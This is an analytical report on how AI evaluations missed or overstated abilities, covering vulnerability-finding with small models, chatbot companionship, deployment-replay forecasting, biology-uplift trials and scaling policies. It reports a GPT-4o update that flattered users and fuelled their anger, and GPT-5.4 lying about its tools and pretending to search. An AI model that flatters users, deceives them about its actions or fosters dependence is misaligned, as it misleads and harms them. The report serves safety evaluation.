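When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, several security researchers asked whether older or smaller models could have found the same decades-old flaws. If so, the public already had access to this ability. Anthropic partly agreed. In a passage quoted by skybrian (2026) in *Claude Mythos preview*, the company said it had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with the older Opus 4.6.

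In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI security services, reports testing eight small or cheap models on a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort gave each model the single function that contained the flaw, with some explanation of what the function did. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

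A reader then suggested testing the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

False alarms matter because most code has no serious flaw. If a share b of functions is flawed, and a model flags flawed functions at rate d and sound ones at rate f, the share of its alarms that are real is

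b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f].

Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed. At Fort's rates (d = 1 and f = 12/18), only about one alarm in 670 would be real. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than a function that was recently dangerous, but even if f were 1%, only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

Fort's first experiment therefore shows that small models can recognise the flaw once somebody has narrowed the search, but not that they could have found it in millions of lines of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* raises the same objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Narrowing the search is a large part of the work. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that covers both finding and fixing flaws, identifies finding them as the main bottleneck.

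Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing helps. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had eight attempts at the FreeBSD flaw. When given the whole file, they named the right function and explained part of the problem in only 2 of 16 runs, not counting runs where this was a secondary finding. When given only the function, they did so in all 16.

A better system can do some of the narrowing itself. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, people chose the file, but the model divided it into sections and a separate agent examined each one. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs.

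If the set-up made no difference, the chance that all three successes in 11 runs would fall among Vidoc's three is

1 / 165 ≈ 0.6%.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the companies used different prompts and scoring. Semgrep's whole-file test gave Opus 4.6 a wrong score, much as Meta's test did for GPT-4 Turbo. In Vidoc's system, however, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and both models got only partial results on the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, an encryption library. Vidoc did not report how many false alarms its agents raised.

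### Searching without a known answer

In *System Over Model*, Fort later removed the need for a human to choose the file. A simple program sent about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of possible flaws passed the program's automatic checks. Fort's team reviewed the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

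With the checks, the models raised fewer false alarms but also missed more real flaws. Fort used three models in both experiments with the FreeBSD flaw. In the new system, their false alarms on repaired code fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, while their detections of the original flaw fell from nine in nine to six in nine. The input had also changed from one function to a whole file, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, describes an outside trial on about 50 files in which two open-weight models at first appeared to miss the flaw, but a second run put that conclusion in doubt.

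The security researcher Niels Provos added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw in 1998. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes using a system to examine that code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it, and Opus 4.6 then demonstrated it with some manual steering. This is weak evidence of independent discovery, because Provos knew where the flaw was.

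The same system later provided better evidence. Running on the open-weight model GLM 5.1, it found an unreported 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, so Provos could not have guided it towards a known answer. A person and a stronger model did help to assess how serious the flaw was. A smaller model could not run the system.

Most of these cases suggest that testing lacked a relevant task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that no benchmark on which models still had room to improve measured how well they find flaws in source code. Epoch instead looked at reports from 21 organisations, in which the number of serious flaws in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding such flaws, and Epoch could not tell how much of the rise came from the new model rather than the extra spending.

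The evidence on attacks is clearer. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into working attacks. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in a browser component, Anthropic found that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. Someone who finds the same flaw with a small model has therefore reproduced only part of what Mythos Preview did.

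### Which models gain most from a better system

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) searched a real program whose flaws were not yet public, to avoid the problem of known answers. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software and confirmed 265 separate security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them over two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were found by only one model.

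They also gave four models either a minimal prompt or a detailed one with a map of how the program's functions connect. The detailed prompt raised the total number of flaws, weighted by severity, by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, 36% for GLM-5.1, and 20% for Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model. For GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four, the gain was 2%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

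In the Naptime tests, by contrast, the weaker model gained almost nothing. This is probably because Naptime's tools helped only if the model could plan and combine many actions, while the map supplied information that a weaker model would have struggled to work out for itself. Goemans and colleagues expect complex systems to add more to stronger models, which fits the Naptime result but not the result with the map.

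Testers can therefore infer little about the gap for a smaller model already in public use from a small gain on a frontier model. Trying a single good system isn't enough either. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran one fixed model on 33 Cybench tasks in several scaffolds. The best single scaffold solved 15 tasks, and the same model solved 19 when different scaffolds worked together and shared findings.

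## Chatbots as companions: a use that tests caught up with later

People could use chatbots as companions without anyone building a new system. As with the magnetron, this was a new use for an existing ability. OpenAI learned only later how many people would turn to its chatbot for company and personal advice, and how its models would respond to them.

### How many people use chatbots this way

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. Willison (2023) quotes an account of an employee betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT could give wrong answers, write too much, guess what a user meant, show bias and sometimes follow harmful instructions. OpenAI did not list emotional attachment, but it did ask users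 to report risks it had not thought of.

By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company "didn't see as much even a year ago" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The broadest recent survey, by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital, covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Исследование* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

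Other surveys give similar figures. Young Life, a Christian organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Among US adults who use the internet, 27% reported significant emotional or social use, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). The surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so their results can't be combined to show a trend.

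Signs of strong attachment are far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.15% of them is 750,000 people.

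Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors could greatly distort these estimates. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the people it counted as attached would have been flagged by mistake. The figures also describe the state users were in without showing whether ChatGPT caused it.

### What OpenAI tested, and when

OpenAI had noticed the risk by August 8, 2024, when it published the *GPT‑4o System Card*. More than 100 outside testers had tried the model, and their topics included people treating it as human. During early testing, some users wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but planned to study emotional reliance further. For other risks, such as the model identifying a speaker from their voice or producing banned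 content, it ran tests and published the scores.

The following spring, an update to GPT-4o showed the harm that could result from the missing tests. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

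OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The results of the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

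The trial with users was unlikely to expose this fault. It included the right users, having real conversations, but OpenAI was measuring whether they were pleased. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a sycophantic model was about as likely to get good ratings as a sound one.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. How far testing lagged behind the use of chatbots as companions depends on the date one counts from.

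| Starting point | Date | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released | November 30, 2022 | 35 months |
| GPT-4o's system card discusses emotional reliance | August 8, 2024 | 15 months |
| OpenAI starts to withdraw the GPT-4o update | April 28, 2025 | 6 months |
| OpenAI releases the GPT-5 version that it later tested | August 15, 2025 | 10 weeks |

The 15-month delay is the most informative. Few people may have been using ChatGPT as a companion in 2022, but by August 2024 OpenAI had published a description of the risk and had examples of it.

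The faulty update changed the model, so it is not evidence of anything hidden in the original GPT-4o. The August version of GPT-5 is a clearer case of late discovery. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 50.7% of that version's answers were acceptable on an emotional-reliance test developed after its release. The model had behaved this way from the start. An updated version released on October 3 scored 97.6%.

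OpenAI had built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low score does not mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong. This choice of cases also makes the improvement look large. Unacceptable answers fell by 95% on the test, while OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in real traffic. When clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time across the mental health topics.

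### Warnings before 2022

People had warned about attachment to chatbots long before ChatGPT. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He wrote in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people quickly confided in it. One was a secretary who had watched him build it and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. The app Replika began offering an AI friend in 2017. In December 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, warned that people who see a conversational system as human may trust it too much and reveal private information.

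The use was therefore foreseeable in November 2022, even if its scale was not. But the warnings were less useful than they look in hindsight, because Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks and a developer reading the paper could not have known which would matter most within three years. That excuse is weaker after August 2024, by which time OpenAI had seen the behaviour in its own tests. A rough test at that point would have needed only a set of conversations and a rule for judging the replies.

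### Evidence of harm and benefit

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her teenage son. In August 2025 a couple in California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son. Both suits alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the death. Court records can include what a chatbot wrote to a vulnerable person, which a survey can't, but they can't establish how often such harm happens, and a complaint gives only one side's account. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said it was working to improve safeguards in long conversations, among other things.

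Surveys cover many more people but cannot separate cause from effect. In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have been more likely to try chatbots. The researchers said their findings could not show which explanation was right. *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (Век, 2026) found that family finances, safety at home and close relationships had the strongest links with how young people rated their lives.

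Experiments can test cause and effect, and their results are mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person and more than after watching videos. The benefit also appeared on repeated days over a week. But the experiments were short and measured how people felt just before and after a conversation, so they could not show whether someone who relied on a companion for a year would see less of their friends.

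A longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in early 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent whatever their group, but this is another correlation because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

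A trial of this size also could not reveal much about the people at greatest risk. If 0.15% of users show signs of strong attachment, a random sample of 981 would include one or two of them. If chatbots comforted most users a little and seriously harmed a few, the average result would look harmless or even good.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In 2026 OpenAI tried to forecast such behaviour by simulating deployment. The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, and had a new model write the next reply in each. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast, and later applied the same checks to the released model's real conversations.

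One advantage is that the model is less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled about 5% of the real ones and about 5% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of traditional tests. OpenAI has started using the method in its reviews before release.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested whether replaying conversations could predict if the rates of nine kinds of banned content would rise or fall over three releases. Its headline result is that the method was right 92% of the time, or in 12 of the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got seven of the 13 right. But a developer doesn't know before release which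 rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, replaying conversations got 20 right (74%) and the older method got 16 right (59%).

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rate, but no better on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed a lot. The team had improved its method and revised its forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. The table shows five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

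| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

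The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as the previous model. It did worse in the three categories closest to companionship, and in each of them assuming no change would have been more accurate. Encouragement of emotional reliance rose to 2.5 times its earlier rate, while the method had predicted a slight drop. The 92% figure leaves this category out because the older method had no score to compare. The rise came about five months after OpenAI promised to test every new model for emotional reliance, so having a test did not keep the rate down.

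The study covers only OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. People looking for company may talk to ChatGPT's default model more often, so these rates may not represent companion use as a whole.

### Why a new use does not appear in the forecast

Suppose that people use a chatbot for several purposes. Let w be the share of conversations devoted to each purpose, and r the rate at which the new model misbehaves in those conversations. The overall rate is

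w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Replaying old conversations measures how often the new model behaves badly in each use (r), but takes each use's share of conversations (w) from the past. If companionship makes up 1% of conversations and the model encourages dependence in 1% of those, it contributes 10 cases per 100,000 conversations. If companionship then grows to 3% of conversations, it contributes 30, even though the model behaves as the forecast assumed. If nobody used the old model for companionship, w is zero, so the forecast for companionship is also zero, however badly the new model would behave.

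Changes in use do not fully explain the error for GPT-5.4. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, so they could separate the effect of old conversations from that of an imperfect replay. With a perfect replay, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so at least part of the threefold error for emotional reliance came from the replay. The researchers consider such faults fixable.

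A lack of relevant conversations is harder to fix. In November 2022, OpenAI had no earlier chat service of this kind to draw on. New features can also create uses that old conversations don't contain, as GPT-4o's realistic voice might have done. Even a large sample can miss very rare harms. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

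Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had more than two years of ChatGPT conversations, many of them presumably personal. Replaying a sample would probably have produced plenty of sycophantic replies, but someone would still have had to recognise them as a problem. The method includes an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers found that this search would have caught the calculator trick when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that is the only new behaviour they could test it on.

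## Biology safeguards and coding tools: when early signs overstated the effect

In most of the cases so far, tests before release missed abilities or hazards. Tests can also overstate what a model can do in practice. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because new models might have been able to help novices make biological weapons. In a later experiment, models of the same generation gave much less practical help than the test scores had suggested.

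Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used before. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added filters that block answers about such weapons and tightened security around the model's weights. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs on its own, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses that level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

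Neither company said that its model had reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if the model did not. Its policy requires stronger protections unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold. OpenAI likewise wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" and was taking a precautionary approach. But the day after the launch, Fortune (2025) wrote that the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful help.

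### The tests behind the two decisions

In Anthropic's most realistic test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3.

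With such small groups, Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. It gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the standard deviation between participants, and each group had nine people, each average has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The standard error of the ratio is then roughly

2.53 × √[(4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²] ≈ 0.47.

The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.5, so the trial could not show whether it was above or below 2.8.

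Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic took as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. It beat the average expert on a virology test, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the threshold of 27. Anthropic also said it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge.

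OpenAI based its decision on a series of small improvements over models that were already close to the threshold. ChatGPT agent corrected faulty laboratory instructions less often than the median of 19 PhD scientists. On 350 virology questions it did no better than earlier models, but it was better at finding obscure information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that OpenAI's o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

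Seven outside experts also tried the model for three to five hours each. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A novice would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use Opus 4, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, among others, without the companies' safety filters. GPT-5 was available only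 for about the last two weeks, and ChatGPT agent was not available at all.

The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to do it, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

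The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | Success rate with AI ÷ success rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three middle tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
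| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This is weaker evidence, because the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the people who kept attending may differ between the groups.

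The AI group did tend to get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished.

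### What a trial of this size could miss

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the main result is based on nine successes in total.

The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial like this would have missed the effect about two times in three.

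Kaur's method for weighing a clean test result applies here. The trial would fail to find a significant benefit at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference, 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and 27% of the time if AI tripled them. A null result therefore reduces the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by only about a third (0.64/0.95 ≈ 0.67), and the odds of a tripling by about 72% (0.27/0.95 ≈ 0.28). The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to the average novice, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

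It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice may still be unable to follow accurate guidance, but wrong answers were one of the things that held back the AI group in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI was still treating its new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology.

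To learn whether the 2025 result understated what Opus 4 itself could do, researchers would have to repeat the trial with the same model and more skilled users.

### Developers who expected AI to save time

A trial in software development found a similar contrast and directly measured how wrong people's expectations were. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was run for METR with 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

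The researchers measured the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers had predicted a fall of 24%, and when the study was over they believed that AI had saved them 20%. In fact, S was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119, although the developers had expected 76 and afterwards thought it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic, predicting falls of 39% and 38%.

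In earlier experiments, programmers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI, but on tasks that researchers had made up. One task was to write a very basic web server that could pass automatic tests. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they knew the unwritten rules of those projects, which the model had less information about. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting its output.

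Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects. It typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works could count such a solution as a success, even though a developer would still have to fix it before the project accepted it.

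The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. An update from METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The result also covers only work on code the developers knew very well, and AI might have helped them with unfamiliar code.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part when they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

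In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in 2025. The self-reported threefold gain is weak evidence, because participants in the 2025 trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Still, the slowdown found in that trial probably no longer holds for most developers. Models, tools and users' habits have all changed since then, so the improvement can't be attributed to a hidden ability in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

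### Why scores exceeded the practical effect

Written tests don't measure skills that people learn by watching and practising. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to explain in text.

The internet group also had eight weeks to find instructions and try again. Of that group, 55.3% succeeded in growing cells, so even perfect help could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 1/0.553, or about 1.8. In a short written test, people without AI have less time to catch up, so AI can make a bigger difference.

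A second study shows how much the type of task can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Many of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial, including o3 and Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who had only the internet. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial was 1.42, with an interval ending at 2.62. The two studies measured different things in different people, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large and in the expected direction.

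Test questions also leave out some of the work that a real problem requires. A post by METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts wrote those questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. When *LABBench2* (2026) made an older set of biology tasks more realistic, for example by requiring models to find information in files and write their own answers, accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

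Users may also fail to get information that a model could provide. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model identify the problem. People who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. When assembling DNA, the AI group requested materials sooner, but the models often suggested the wrong ones, so the group was no quicker to request the right ones.

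This last cause can also make a trial understate what a model will do later. If a model working alone beats a novice who uses it, better users could get more from the same model. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training in using AI. Later users may have more experience, or an interface that asks them for missing details and tells them when to send a photograph. But more experience may not help. Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and the AI group in the laboratory was less confident that the models were helpful in week eight than in week two.

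### Which tests overstate and which understate

The mistake was to treat Opus 4's earlier scores as a measure of its practical effect, which can be much smaller than the scores suggest. The laboratory result did not show that the scores themselves were wrong.

Tests tend to overstate a model's real-world effect when they use well-prepared questions, grade a plan that nobody carries out, grade code only with automated checks, which don't show whether a project would accept it, or simulate cyberattacks on networks that nobody is defending. They tend to understate a model's ability when they use a poor prompt or scaffold, stop the model early, or rely on inexperienced users. Some tests do both, such as hacking exercises with no defenders and a small token budget.

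Even a trial with real people has errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, which made the tasks easier than a real attempt. They also studied novices, while OpenAI's experts expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most.

A measured benefit also has to be translated into an estimate of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how risk would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

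A company evaluating a coding tool cares most about the average benefit, because it wants to know how much time its whole staff will save. The risk from biological weapons may depend more on a few unusually able or persistent people than on the average novice, and a trial with 77 people in the AI group is unlikely to include many such people.

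## Rules that allow for later discoveries

At release, a developer knows how a model scored on tests but not what users will get it to do a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a policy to deal with this uncertainty, and lawmakers in Europe and California have drawn on such policies. Anthropic first set fixed numbers for its tests and margins, but dropped them when it could not show they were right.

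### Anthropic's early numbers

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the rules of the first version, from September 2023. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would need about six times the effective compute to become dangerous.

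That buffer was narrow. If Anthropic kept training a model until the next test was almost due, the model would use up a factor of four, leaving only

6 / 4 = 1.5

for everything that users might add. Most of the post-training improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a factor of five, so one good scaffold could have taken the model past the limit before the next three-monthly test.

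Anthropic also had trouble keeping to the rules. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it had found by October 2024. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, which Google's researchers had published more than two years earlier. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

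In the October 2024 version, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. It also replaced the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer with two general requirements. Testers had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further research would change the results.

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers concern new models, so if an outsider built a scaffold that made an old model far more capable, Anthropic could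 wait up to six months to address it in the next regular report.

The rewrite also weakened the consequences of a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now makes most such pauses depend on what its competitors do, arguing that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and at the end of November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause does not address abilities that people may still find in models already on sale.

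### How the three policies compare

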